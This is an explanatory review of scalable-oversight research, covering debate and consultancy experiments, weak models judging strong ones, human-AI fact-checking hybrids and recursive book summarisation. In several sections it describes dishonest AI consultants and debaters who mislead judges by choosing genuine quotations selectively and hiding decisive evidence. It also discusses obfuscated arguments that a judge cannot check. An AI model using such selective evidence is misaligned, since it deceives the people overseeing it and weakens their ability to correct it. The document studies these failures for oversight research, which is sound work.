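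Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and the consultancies began months after the debates, so the conditions were not perfectly matched. Debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds to the consultancies' 4.0, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. The scoring rule gives −1 to a judge who says 50% at the start and stops. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so by this measure only the debates were better than stopping at the start.

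Consultants quoted more new text per round than the two debaters combined, but a dishonest consultant could choose genuine quotations that favoured the wrong answer and leave out those that would have settled the question. A quotation check protects the judge from invented evidence but doesn't prevent this kind of selection. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time, and in 52% of all consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant.

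In 46% of the debates that ended in a mistake, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could rebut the other.

When GPT-4 took the experts' roles, debate lost its advantage, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted much less than the human debaters and often repeated itself. It also rarely convinced judges of a wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, and only 74% when it argued for the right one.

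### Model debaters

Khan and colleagues made models much better at debating. For each turn, their system generated 16 candidate arguments from GPT-4-Turbo, and another copy of the model, which had no access to the story, picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per debater per round. The researchers trained and selected human judges, who made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

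The table puts these results beside the earlier ones.

| Experts | Judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (Michael and colleagues) | Humans | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | Humans | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Humans | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |

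The human judges were almost as accurate as people who can read the story, whose accuracy Khan and colleagues expected to be at least 89%. The judges' confidence also indicated how likely they were to be right. In debates with a fixed transcript, excluding judgements made with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the experts were. As debaters became more persuasive, model judges became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending correct answers than wrong ones. More persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate. These results are encouraging for debate as a training method, since training would reward persuasion. But the models had been trained on human feedback to be honest, which may have made them worse at defending falsehoods than a deceptive model would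 be.

The main weakness was again the choice of evidence. Poor quotations by the debater defending the correct answer contributed to 67% of the debates that the judge got wrong. In 26% of them, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations at all.

### What changed between the failures and the successes

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why they succeeded where Parrish and colleagues had not. Their debates had no fixed length, so a debater always had to expect another rebuttal. Their judges could ask questions. The judges also could not see the story, so they had to rely on the debaters instead of skimming it.

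Later results count against the first two. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds in advance, and their human judges were equally accurate whether they could ask questions or only read a finished transcript. Their model judges did best after one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) likewise reports that judges were as accurate after one turn as after two. However, it finds that models trained to win debates helped the judge more than models trained as separate consultants, even in a single turn, where neither side can answer the other.

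The remaining difference is that the 2024 judges could not read the story, which changed what researchers were measuring. In 2022, judges who read no arguments still had the quotations and some time with the text. In 2024, judges without a debate had only the question and two possible answers. The measured benefit of debate in 2024 therefore includes the value of the quotations, which both groups had in 2022.

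Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations contributed by removing either the quotations or the arguments from debates with a model judge. Compared with the full debate, accuracy fell without the quotations and rose without the arguments. This agrees with the 2022 finding that quotations help and arguments don't. In a survey of 16 human judges, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations.

In these experiments, debate seems to work mainly by having two opposed experts select evidence. The results with dishonest consultants showed that the opposition matters, and the experts' skill in selecting evidence matters too. The debaters' prose may matter less than one would expect in a debate, although the test without arguments used only model judges, which might be easier to mislead than people.

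### Missing information and missing ability

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared tasks where a text is hidden from the judge with tasks where the judge sees everything the debaters see but is a weaker model. The researchers, who worked at Google, used copies of its model Gemini Pro 1.5 as debaters. The judges were that same model and three weaker ones. They answered 128 two-option questions from each of nine datasets.

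Three of the nine datasets had a text that only the debaters could read. Five had no such text and covered exam subjects, common misconceptions, graduate-level science, formal logic, and school mathematics. In the mathematics dataset, the judge chose between two short programs. The ninth dataset combined text and images, which both the debaters and the judge could see.

| Judge | Hidden text: debate compared with judge alone | No hidden text: debate compared with judge alone |
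|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same as debaters) | Better | Worse |

Debate made no significant difference on the questions with images, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge. The two middle rows are the most relevant to oversight, because those judges were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow their arguments. Debate helped these judges when they lacked the text, but did little or nothing for them when they lacked ability.

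Khan and colleagues had seen similar results in smaller tests. When GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself, debate did worse than simpler methods on nine of ten benchmarks. Claude 2, a weaker model, did no better on MMLU when it judged GPT-4 debaters than when it answered alone.

One explanation for the difference is that a judge who lacks a text but reads well can use a quotation as soon as it appears, while a judge who can't follow a logical inference gains nothing from seeing it written out. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on formal logic in which their strongest judge had chosen wrongly. In 11 of them, a logical error by the judge caused the wrong choice. The debaters had split the problem into parts, but the judge could not evaluate the part that decided the answer, even though the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument.

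Giving a judge the information it lacks helps only if the judge has some ability to use it. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, lacked the text just as the other judges did and received similar quotations from it, but did no better with them than when it answered alone.

Debate might still make up for missing ability, despite the results without a hidden text. Those judges could answer many questions without help, which left less room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge models had much more training in answering questions than in judging debates. And when Khan and colleagues assigned a plainly false answer to debaters trained to be honest, the debaters often conceded, so the debates may have been poor tests.

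Using consultancy as the baseline makes debate look better than it might in practice. If human judges were right in 60% of sessions with a dishonest consultant and 74% overall, they were right in about 88% of sessions with an honest one, assuming the two kinds of session were equally common. Judges would match the 84% they achieved with debate if the consultant were honest in about 86% of sessions. Kenton and colleagues let their model choose which answer to defend, and on the hidden-text tasks it chose the correct one 88% of the time. On those tasks, judges were more accurate with a consultant than with a debate in which the same model had chosen its side.

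But judges found that consultant just as convincing when it was wrong. With an opponent present, they caught far more of its errors but also rejected some correct answers. Training rewards whatever the judge approves, so catching errors can matter more there than the average score.

### Whether hiding the text is an artificial handicap

Kenton and colleagues object that a judge who may see only short quotations is "artificially limited". Showing the judge the whole text removes this limit, and in their experiment it worked better than debate for every judge model. They also question whether real overseers will have anything like the quotation checker. A superhuman model would probably also be better than people at mathematics, reasoning and creative work, and giving people more to read would not remove that advantage.

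Michael and colleagues defend the design as a model of supervising a system that knows far more than the supervisor. Nobody can read everything a language model has read, so a supervisor will have to rely on selections. Their judges read about 1,000 words per session, around a fifth of the length of a story, which suggests that supervision can still work this way. The reading saved could be much greater with a legal archive or a year of computer logs.

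Khan and colleagues give a more practical reply, which is that a judge who already has the information can ignore the debate, and researchers then learn little about whether debate works. Hiding the text also lets researchers use the best available model as the judge, because even a strong model lacks the information if it can't read the text.

These replies work best when a trusted text exists but is too long for the judge to read. The objection is stronger for knowledge that has no such source. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without a quotation checker, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. They expect debates in other fields to need their own kinds of evidence, such as simulations or experimental data, and note that some of what a model has learned may be impossible to cite. Michael and colleagues give the example of intuition formed over many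 cases, which even an honest expert may be unable to justify briefly.

### Human judges without a hidden text

Model judges may also be poor substitutes for people. Khan and colleagues' human judges scored 12 points higher than their model judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares human and model judges without using a hidden text. The judges state their beliefs before the debate, which shows whether the debate changes a mistaken one. The paper reports that people corrected their beliefs and weaker models did not.

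That result makes the failures of model judges weaker evidence about how human judges would do. It also addresses a limitation of the earlier work, where judges began with almost no opinion about the story and so had nothing to correct. However, the study estimates the gap in ability between the human judges and the models only roughly, from the judges' lack of expertise, the models' benchmark scores and the judges' accuracy before the debate. It also finds that the gap varies between judges.

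### What the theory asks of the judge

The theory of debate mostly concerns judges who lack ability. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the right answer is a function that is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, an ideal judge can certify answers to any problem in PSPACE. This class contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes far too long for the judge to repeat.

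Such power is possible because the judge doesn't follow the whole computation. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses a protocol in which one debater makes a claim about each step of a long computation and the other may challenge any of them. The judge rules only on the disputed step, with the help of a trusted source of human judgement. In the experiments, by contrast, judges read whole transcripts. The protocol assumes that the opponent can find the faulty step. Obfuscated arguments, which are long chains of reasoning with a flaw that neither side can locate, may make this impossible. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes rules meant to avoid that problem.

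The judge still has to decide the last step correctly, however capable the debaters are. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes this explicit for a person who questions a single model. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If a check misses a false claim at most 20% of the time and the person makes a mistake at most 10% of the time, a false claim survives one check with a probability of at most 30%, and three independent checks with a probability of at most 2.7%. More checks don't help if the person cannot perform them at all.

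Debate is also limited by what the debaters know. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assumes that the judge is less capable than at least one of two advisers and almost always chooses one of their answers. The judge's accuracy can therefore barely exceed the share of questions on which at least one adviser finishes with the right answer. This is the same oracle ceiling as before, but for two advisers instead of a human and a model. In the hidden-text experiments, the ceiling was 100% because one of the debaters was assigned the correct answer. If two copies of a model choose their own answers, both may be wrong, and a judge who knows less than they do is unlikely to supply the right one.

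## Fact-checking with search results or with the model's verdict

A fact-checker with a web browser may find evidence that a model missed, unlike a debate judge who can't read the story and depends on the debaters for every passage. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of combining such fact-checkers with a more accurate AI. In hybridisation, the people and the AI answer separately, and a rule determines which answer to use for each item. In assistance, people see some of the AI's output before they answer. Assistance worked best when people saw the AI's evidence without its verdict.

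### Crowdworkers and a more accurate AI

The task was to decide whether a sentence written by a chatbot was accurate. Researchers at Google DeepMind took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact-checking voted on each sentence, and their majority verdicts became the answer key. The non-experts were crowdworkers recruited through Prolific, whom the researchers had screened for general competence but not for skill at checking facts.

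The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. It split a sentence into factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied for each claim, and gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict on the sentence. The model's confidence was the share of the remaining outputs that agreed with this verdict. For example, if 24 of 30 usable outputs rated a sentence accurate, the confidence was 80%.

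Skilled raters wrote the demonstrations used to train this model, so the experiment departs from Cotra's rule against expert input. It therefore tests how well non-experts can use a good fact-checking model, not whether they could have produced one.

The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences and individual crowdworkers on 75.1%. A majority vote among the crowdworkers was right on 80.6% according to the paper's main text, but 84.7% according to its appendix.

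### Sending uncertain statements to people

Although the people were less accurate overall, they could still help if they were more accurate on some sentences and a rule could find those sentences. Hybridisation by confidence works as follows:

1. Collect statements with known answers, and have the AI and the people rate them separately.
2. Calibrate the AI's confidence by checking how often it is right at each level. A well-calibrated AI is right on about 60% of the statements to which it gives 60% confidence.
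3. Measure the people's accuracy at the same levels, and set a threshold T below which they are right more often than the AI.
4. For each new statement, keep the AI's answer if its confidence is above T. Otherwise, send the statement to a person and use the person's answer.

Sending a share s of the statements to people changes the overall accuracy by s × (h − a), where h is the people's accuracy on those statements and a is the AI's.

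Suppose an AI gives 1,000 statements one of three confidence levels, all well calibrated:

| AI's confidence | Statements | AI right | Person right | Effect of sending them to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 700 | 665 | 574 | −91 |
| 75% | 200 | 150 | 146 | −4 |
| 55% | 100 | 55 | 68 | +13 |

The AI alone gets 870 statements right and the person alone 788. If the person takes over only the statements with 55% confidence, the total rises to 883. If the person also takes those with 75% confidence, it falls to 879.

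Even in the bottom row, sending a statement to the person sometimes does harm. The person might correct 30 of the AI's 45 errors but get 17 of its 55 correct answers wrong, for a net gain of 13. The opportunity here is 30% and the risk is 17%, and sending statements helps as long as the opportunity is larger than the risk.

The rule fails if the AI's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy. The 100 statements with the lowest confidence would then be no harder than the rest. The AI would get about 87 of them right and the person about 79, so sending them to the person would result in about eight fewer correct answers.

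Jain and colleagues used a threshold of 0.62, which left 280 sentences, or 15%, for people to judge. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people's majority vote 71.3%. Both did worse than on the other sentences, but the AI's accuracy fell further. Using the majority vote for these sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, a small but statistically significant gain (p = 0.012).

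The people mostly had no special knowledge of the subject, and the AI could search the web too. But they made mistakes on partly different sentences than the AI did, which is a weak form of complementary skill. The confidence rule made this skill useful by identifying the sentences where it mattered.

The rule can't find errors that the AI makes confidently. Repeated sampling measures how consistent a model is, so a false belief that recurs in nearly every output gets high confidence. By the published percentages, the AI made about 236 errors, and about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences that went to people. Nobody checked the other 125 or so because they were above the threshold. Even if the people had made no mistakes, overall accuracy could not have exceeded 93.5%.

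The researchers chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain on new sentences might be smaller. The result doesn't depend on one exact value, though, because a range of thresholds below 0.74 also outperformed the AI.

### What to show the person

In a second round, the researchers tested whether the AI could also help people with the sentences it was unsure about. Its verdicts on these were worse than people's own, so showing them its output might do harm. The researchers compared unassisted people with nine groups who saw different parts of the output. Each group had about 72 people, and nobody was in more than one.

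The parts were the search results, the selected quotations, the reasoning, the verdicts and the confidence score. One group saw a simple debate, in which one complete output argued that the sentence was accurate and another argued that it was not. The table gives individuals' average accuracy, in per cent, on the 280 sentences for the conditions with the most detailed results.

| What the person saw | All sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
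|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results | 68.7 | no significant change | no significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8 | 86 | about 45 |
| Two opposed outputs | 64.9 | no significant change | no significant change |

The 45% figure is calculated from the rest of its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy on these sentences. One caption in the paper gives 69.3% for unassisted people, but 67.3% fits the other figures.

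Only search results with quotations significantly improved average accuracy (p = 0.023), but with nine forms of assistance, one such result could easily be due to chance. The last two columns, which are more informative, show that quotations helped people when the AI's verdict was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong.

Showing the verdict with the reasoning helped more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong people did much worse than without assistance. This over-reliance was statistically significant with or without the confidence score (p < 0.001 in both cases), and also when people saw only the verdict and the confidence score (p = 0.042). The verdict alone significantly improved accuracy when the AI was right, and the drop when it was wrong was not statistically significant.

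Warnings and financial incentives did not prevent over-reliance. The display had warnings in several places that the output could be misleading, and the tutorial included a warning that the assistant made mistakes. In a further test, people could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right, but a wrong verdict shown with its reasoning still misled them.

People who read the debate didn't over-rely on the AI, but the debate didn't help them when the AI was right. The researchers suggest that people may have ignored the two long texts, and note that the model wasn't trained to argue for both sides.

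### Why evidence and verdicts have different effects

A quotation gives people information they might not have found. They still have to decide whether it supports the sentence, and they can compare it with what they know or find elsewhere. This splits the task so that the AI does the searching and a non-expert can judge the result, much as in the debates where judges relied on quotations from a hidden story.

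A verdict gives people the answer to the question they are supposed to judge. Someone who always accepts the AI's verdict gets the AI's score, which is 60.5% on these 280 sentences and lower than people score working alone. They also cannot correct any of its mistakes. A written explanation can make copying feel like checking, because its reasoning leads to the verdict.

In the 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, voting added little on MMLU, where people relied on facts from the model that they couldn't check. Voting may also add less when people see the model's verdict. In the third round of the Google DeepMind experiment, voting at the best threshold for each display raised hybrid accuracy by 0.8 points when people saw search results and quotations, but only by 0.2 when they saw everything, including the model's verdict. The researchers did not test whether this difference was due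 to chance.

A person who relies on quotations still depends partly on the AI, because the AI chooses them. A program checked that the quotations matched the web pages, but a model could still leave out evidence against its answer, as the dishonest consultants did in the debate experiments. This model had learned to search for evidence on both sides. Quotations might help less if a model's training rewarded it for persuading the rater.

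An earlier experiment found the same contrast with a weaker model. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, which other people had written to fool fact-checkers. One group saw only the claims. Three others also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, GPT-3.5's verdict with an explanation, or both. A fifth group saw one explanation of why each claim was true and another of why it was false.

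| What the person saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with the explanation and 73% with the paragraphs, compared with 59% without help. They took one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs. But GPT-3.5's verdicts were right on 78% of the claims, so people who read its explanations did slightly worse than if they had accepted every verdict.

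Adding the paragraphs to the explanation did not significantly reduce the harm from wrong verdicts. People who saw only the explanation and still corrected the model had most often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. A consistent false explanation wouldn't give them that clue.

The two experiments differ on whether search results help. In the study by Si and colleagues, unedited paragraphs raised accuracy by 14 points, while Jain and colleagues found no benefit from search results without selected quotations. This is probably because people in Jain's study could already search the web, whereas Si's study compared the paragraphs with no evidence at all. For people who can search, the AI may help mainly by selecting quotations.

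These figures also suggest when a verdict is worth showing. Let p be the share of claims on which the AI is right. From the results of Si and colleagues, the expected accuracy is:

With the explanation and verdict: 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p)

With the paragraphs: 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p)

People do equally well with the paragraphs and with the AI's verdict when p is about 70%, and better with the paragraphs when p is lower. Above about 73%, accepting the AI's answer without involving a person is more accurate than showing a person its verdict. Showing the verdict is therefore the most accurate option only when p is between about 70% and 73%.

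The same calculation with the results of Jain and colleagues gives about 74% to 76%. These numbers are rough, since people's accuracy would change if the claims became easier or harder. But they show why hybridisation and evidence work well together. Hybridisation keeps the AI's answers where the AI is reliable and gives people the statements where a verdict is most likely to mislead them.

### The effect of practice

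Jain and colleagues then had more people rate the uncertain sentences with search results and quotations, and took the majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Hybrid accuracy reached 91.3%, the best result in the paper and two percentage points above the hybrid with unassisted people.

Practice probably explains part of those two points. The unassisted ratings came from the first round, and many of the people who used the quotations had probably done similar work since then. The second round is a fairer test because all its groups worked over the same period. In that round, quotations raised individual accuracy by six points on the 280 sentences, or just under one point across all 1,918.

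In a third round with the same pool of crowdworkers, individual accuracy without assistance was 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Hybridisation still outperformed the AI alone, reaching 90.3% with majority votes from unassisted workers and 90.5% when workers saw quotations, so the quotations no longer made a real difference. Showing workers the complete output with its confidence score lowered individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

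Better raters probably find much of the evidence themselves, so quotations help them less, and a wrong verdict from the model can overturn more of their correct judgements. Assistance that works in a sandwiching experiment with beginners may therefore fail with the same people a few months later. The gain from hybridisation lasted longer because it requires only a group of statements on which people are more accurate than the AI.

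### How unusual this result is

On average, people working with AI outperform people alone but do worse than whichever of the two does better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, measured both effects in 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The combinations scored an average of 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) higher than people alone and 0.23 lower than the better of people or AI alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

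The combinations did better than the stronger of the two alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), and worse when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments tested two tasks with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People who classified images of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People who tried to detect fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, less than the 73% they would have scored by accepting all its answers.

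Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. Jain and colleagues met this condition in a task where the AI was better overall by sending people only the sentences on which people outperformed it.

The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost performance on decisions, where people chose among options or gave a number (g = −0.27), and on average gained on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant.

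Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. This could be because explanations help when the AI is right and hurt when it is wrong, but the meta-analysis did not test this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed its 74 papers and found that explanations were associated with gains when people also learned the correct answers, and with losses when they did not. Real supervisors would often not learn the correct answers.

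In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three of the 106 experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the work in advance:

- Physical therapists corrected an AI's analysis of a patient's movements, and the AI then made the assessment. Together they were 93% accurate, compared with 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI.
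- An AI classified the images on which it expected to do better than a person, and left the rest to people. The result was 84% accuracy, compared with 67% for people and 75% for the AI.
- An AI drafted summaries, and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, while people who wrote their own scored 5.8.

The average gain in these experiments was 0.22, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so this average is weak evidence about dividing work in general. The image experiment is the closest to that of Jain and colleagues, but it used an estimate of the person's chance of being right on each image, whereas Jain and colleagues used a single threshold on the AI's confidence.

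Newer systems show the same overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI combinations outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two, human or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies did not measure the AI alone.

This time, experiments that divided the work did significantly better than those that didn't, when results were measured against the better party working alone (p = 0.031). The finding is exploratory because the analysis tested many features without correcting for their number. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

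## Book summaries built from passages a person can check

Judging a summary of a novel normally requires reading the novel. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels using feedback from people who didn't need to have read them. They split the task so that people judged a page or two of text at a time. People who had read the books then scored the finished summaries. The experiment therefore has the structure of sandwiching, although its supervisors and experts were equally skilled and differed only in how much of the book they had read.

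### From passages to a summary of the book

The procedure has three steps:

1. If a text is short enough, the model summarises it directly.
2. If it is longer, a program cuts it into pieces of similar length, preferably at chapter or paragraph breaks, and the model summarises each piece.
3. The program joins these summaries in order and the model summarises the result. This repeats until one summary remains.

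| Level | What the model summarises | Steps per book | Maximum length of each summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | About 600 tokens of the book | About 200 | 128 tokens |
| First merge | 10 to 13 passage summaries | About 20 | 192 tokens |
| Higher merges | 2 to 8 summaries | A few | 384 tokens |

*OpenAI Summarizing Books*, from the newsletter Dynamically Typed, reports that the 25,433 words of *Romeo and Juliet* became 72 summaries totaling 5,809 words, then seven totaling 692 words, and finally one of 116 words.

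The model, like the people, needed the books split into passages, because it could process only 2,048 tokens at once. To make later passages understandable, the program supplied as many preceding summaries from the same level as would fit.

Paid raters first wrote summaries, which the model learned to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and reinforcement learning trained the model to write more like the ones they preferred. Raters looked for accuracy, coherence and coverage of the important events. At higher levels they also favoured summaries that described larger developments over lists of events.

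Raters judged one step at a time. When a summary was based on shorter summaries, they compared it with those, not with the book, and treated the shorter summaries as correct.

Splitting books into passages saved a great deal of time. Raters took about two and a half minutes to read a passage and one and a half to compare two summaries of it. Reading and summarising a whole book took over 13 hours, more than 50 times as long as a single short task. In the time needed for 100,000 short tasks, the same people could have read and summarised at most 2,000 books.

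### A person with many model helpers

The method is a version of amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) for tasks that no person can perform or judge alone. A person H receives a question, puts simpler questions to several copies of a model X, and combines their answers. The person and the copies form a team, written Amplify^H(X). X then learns to give the team's answer by itself, and the person repeats the process with copies of the improved X.

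At first X answers at random, so the team can answer only what the person could answer alone. Once X has learned those answers, the person can use them to answer slightly harder questions, and X then learns those answers too.

Christiano and colleagues tested this on five algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one puzzle, a rule σ sends each of 64 items to one of the 64, and the question is where an item x ends up after many applications. The program could look up a single application and knew how to halve a longer chain:

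σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

To find where x ends up after eight applications, the program uses one copy of X to find where it is after four, then another copy to find where that item goes after four more. Once X can handle four applications reliably, the team can train it to handle eight.

A model trained with amplification learned all five puzzles almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that split the questions, while the other model needed tens of millions of answers.

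But the puzzles could be split perfectly into parts, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their results don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks. Amplification depends on a person being able to coordinate several copies of a model to do better than one copy. The improvement can be small, because the model only needs to learn from something slightly better than itself.

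Wu and colleagues tested the idea on a task that doesn't split perfectly. A rater who judges a merged summary gets help from models that have already read the passages. Unlike the person in the 2018 scheme, this rater doesn't choose what to ask the models, because a program has already divided the book. Wu and colleagues also left out the final stage of amplification, in which a model would learn to summarise a whole book in one step. That stage would have required a model that could process far more text at once.

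### What readers of the books thought

For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the book review site Goodreads. The model had seen none of them in training. Two raters read each book, wrote a summary, and then rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed almost 80% of the time on which of the model's summaries was better.

On average, the best model's summaries scored significantly worse than those written by people. Just over 5% of them received a 6, and just over 15% received a 5. The average human-written summary scored about 6, according to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021).

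Judgements of single steps still improved the summaries of whole books. The largest model did significantly better after reinforcement learning than after only imitating human summaries, although the reinforcement learning version had also received more training data. More surprisingly, raters hardly needed to go beyond the beginning of a book. A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages (roughly a twentieth of a book) and the step that merged them did about as well as one trained on steps from the whole process.

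This makes supervision cheaper, but it also means judging the later and higher steps brought no measurable benefit. One possible reason is that the summaries got worse from one level to the next. Raters agreed with each other less often when they found the summaries they worked from incoherent.

The finished summaries also scored well below the individual steps. Readers complained most often that the model confused characters and attributed actions to the wrong people. It also missed the point of some books, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Many summaries read like lists of events, gave too much weight to early chapters, or lost track when a story jumped in time. All six nonfiction books among the 40 were in the top 11 by average rating, probably because nonfiction passages more often state their point outright.

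One of the model's worse summaries was of the novel *In an Instant*. In a human-written summary, Finn dies in a crash and watches over the survivors as a ghost, including her friend Maureen, known as Mo. In the model's summary, the crash kills Mo, who later notices her mother at a wedding and sends someone to ask her to dance. Readers rated the model's summary 2 out of 7.

### Where the split lost information

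Competent judgement of each part caused the least trouble of the three things decomposition needs, because almost anyone can compare a page of fiction with a short summary of it. The more serious faults came from what the split left out and how the parts were combined.

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants to dance, but the passage alone does not. The model wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage, and a rater with only the passage would have had little reason to object. At the next level the rater sees only the summary, so a merged summary that included the proposal would look accurate, and one that correctly mentioned a dance would look wrong.

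Wu and colleagues considered letting raters consult the original text at higher levels, which could have caught this mistake. They decided against it because the models could not take in enough text and because it would have complicated the raters' work.

Checking the text helps only if the rater suspects a problem. Imagine a mystery with 20 chapters of ten passages each. In chapter 2, Clara says at dinner that she has never been to Lisbon. In chapter 20, the inspector reads four names, including Clara's, from an old Lisbon hotel register. Readers have to work out for themselves that she lied.

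The rater for the dinner passage compares two summaries, one that mentions Lisbon and one that instead describes a quarrel about a will. The instructions penalise trivial details, so the rater prefers the second, and training makes the model more likely to leave out remarks like the one about Lisbon. In chapter 20, Clara's name is one of four in a list. The model's input has room for summaries of only about the last ten passages, or one chapter, so nothing marks her name as important. The rater reasonably prefers a summary that mentions only that the inspector searched hotel records.

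Both facts are gone by the first merge. Everyone judged correctly on the evidence they had, but the book summary omits the lie that solves the case. As in the two-bit example, neither fact means anything without the other. More careful raters would make the same choices, and later steps can't restore facts that were already left out.

A detail is more likely to survive summarisation if the model is given a question that the detail helps answer. In a small trial, Wu and colleagues added a question about the book to every step and told the model to answer it or summarise whatever was relevant. They could answer 29 of 100 questions correctly from the final text, compared with 10 from ordinary summaries. If the question were whether Clara had lied about Lisbon, the summaries of both passages would have included the relevant details.

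In the original amplification scheme, a person who reached the hotel register could ask a helper whether Clara had mentioned Lisbon before. The loss in this example is therefore partly due to the fixed, one-way split rather than to decomposition itself. But someone has to think of each new question, and answering it means going through the book again. Wu and colleagues doubt that a better split would solve everything. A growing resentment between two characters may appear only in dozens of small gestures, each too minor for a chapter summary, and nobody would know to ask about them.

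### Models that read the whole book

Many language models can now process 100,000 tokens or more, enough for a shorter novel. *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling* (2024) compared merging with summarising a book in one go and with incremental updating, where the model revises a running summary after each piece. Merging is still used for longer books, as in *BookAsSumQA* (2025). *BooookScore* (2023) found that merging gave more coherent summaries than incremental updating, though sometimes with less detail.

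Reading everything at once should help with Clara's lie, because the model has both facts in front of it. But models become less reliable as texts get longer. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) separates errors caused by length from those caused by dependence between the pieces and those made in combining them. If errors caused by length grow faster than the length itself and the pieces depend little on each other, a weaker model that works piece by piece can outperform a stronger one that reads everything at once. By this account, a mystery is a bad candidate for splitting. A compromise is to give the model some of the original text again when it merges summaries. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) reports that this generally makes summaries more faithful to the source, although people checked the results for only one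 book.

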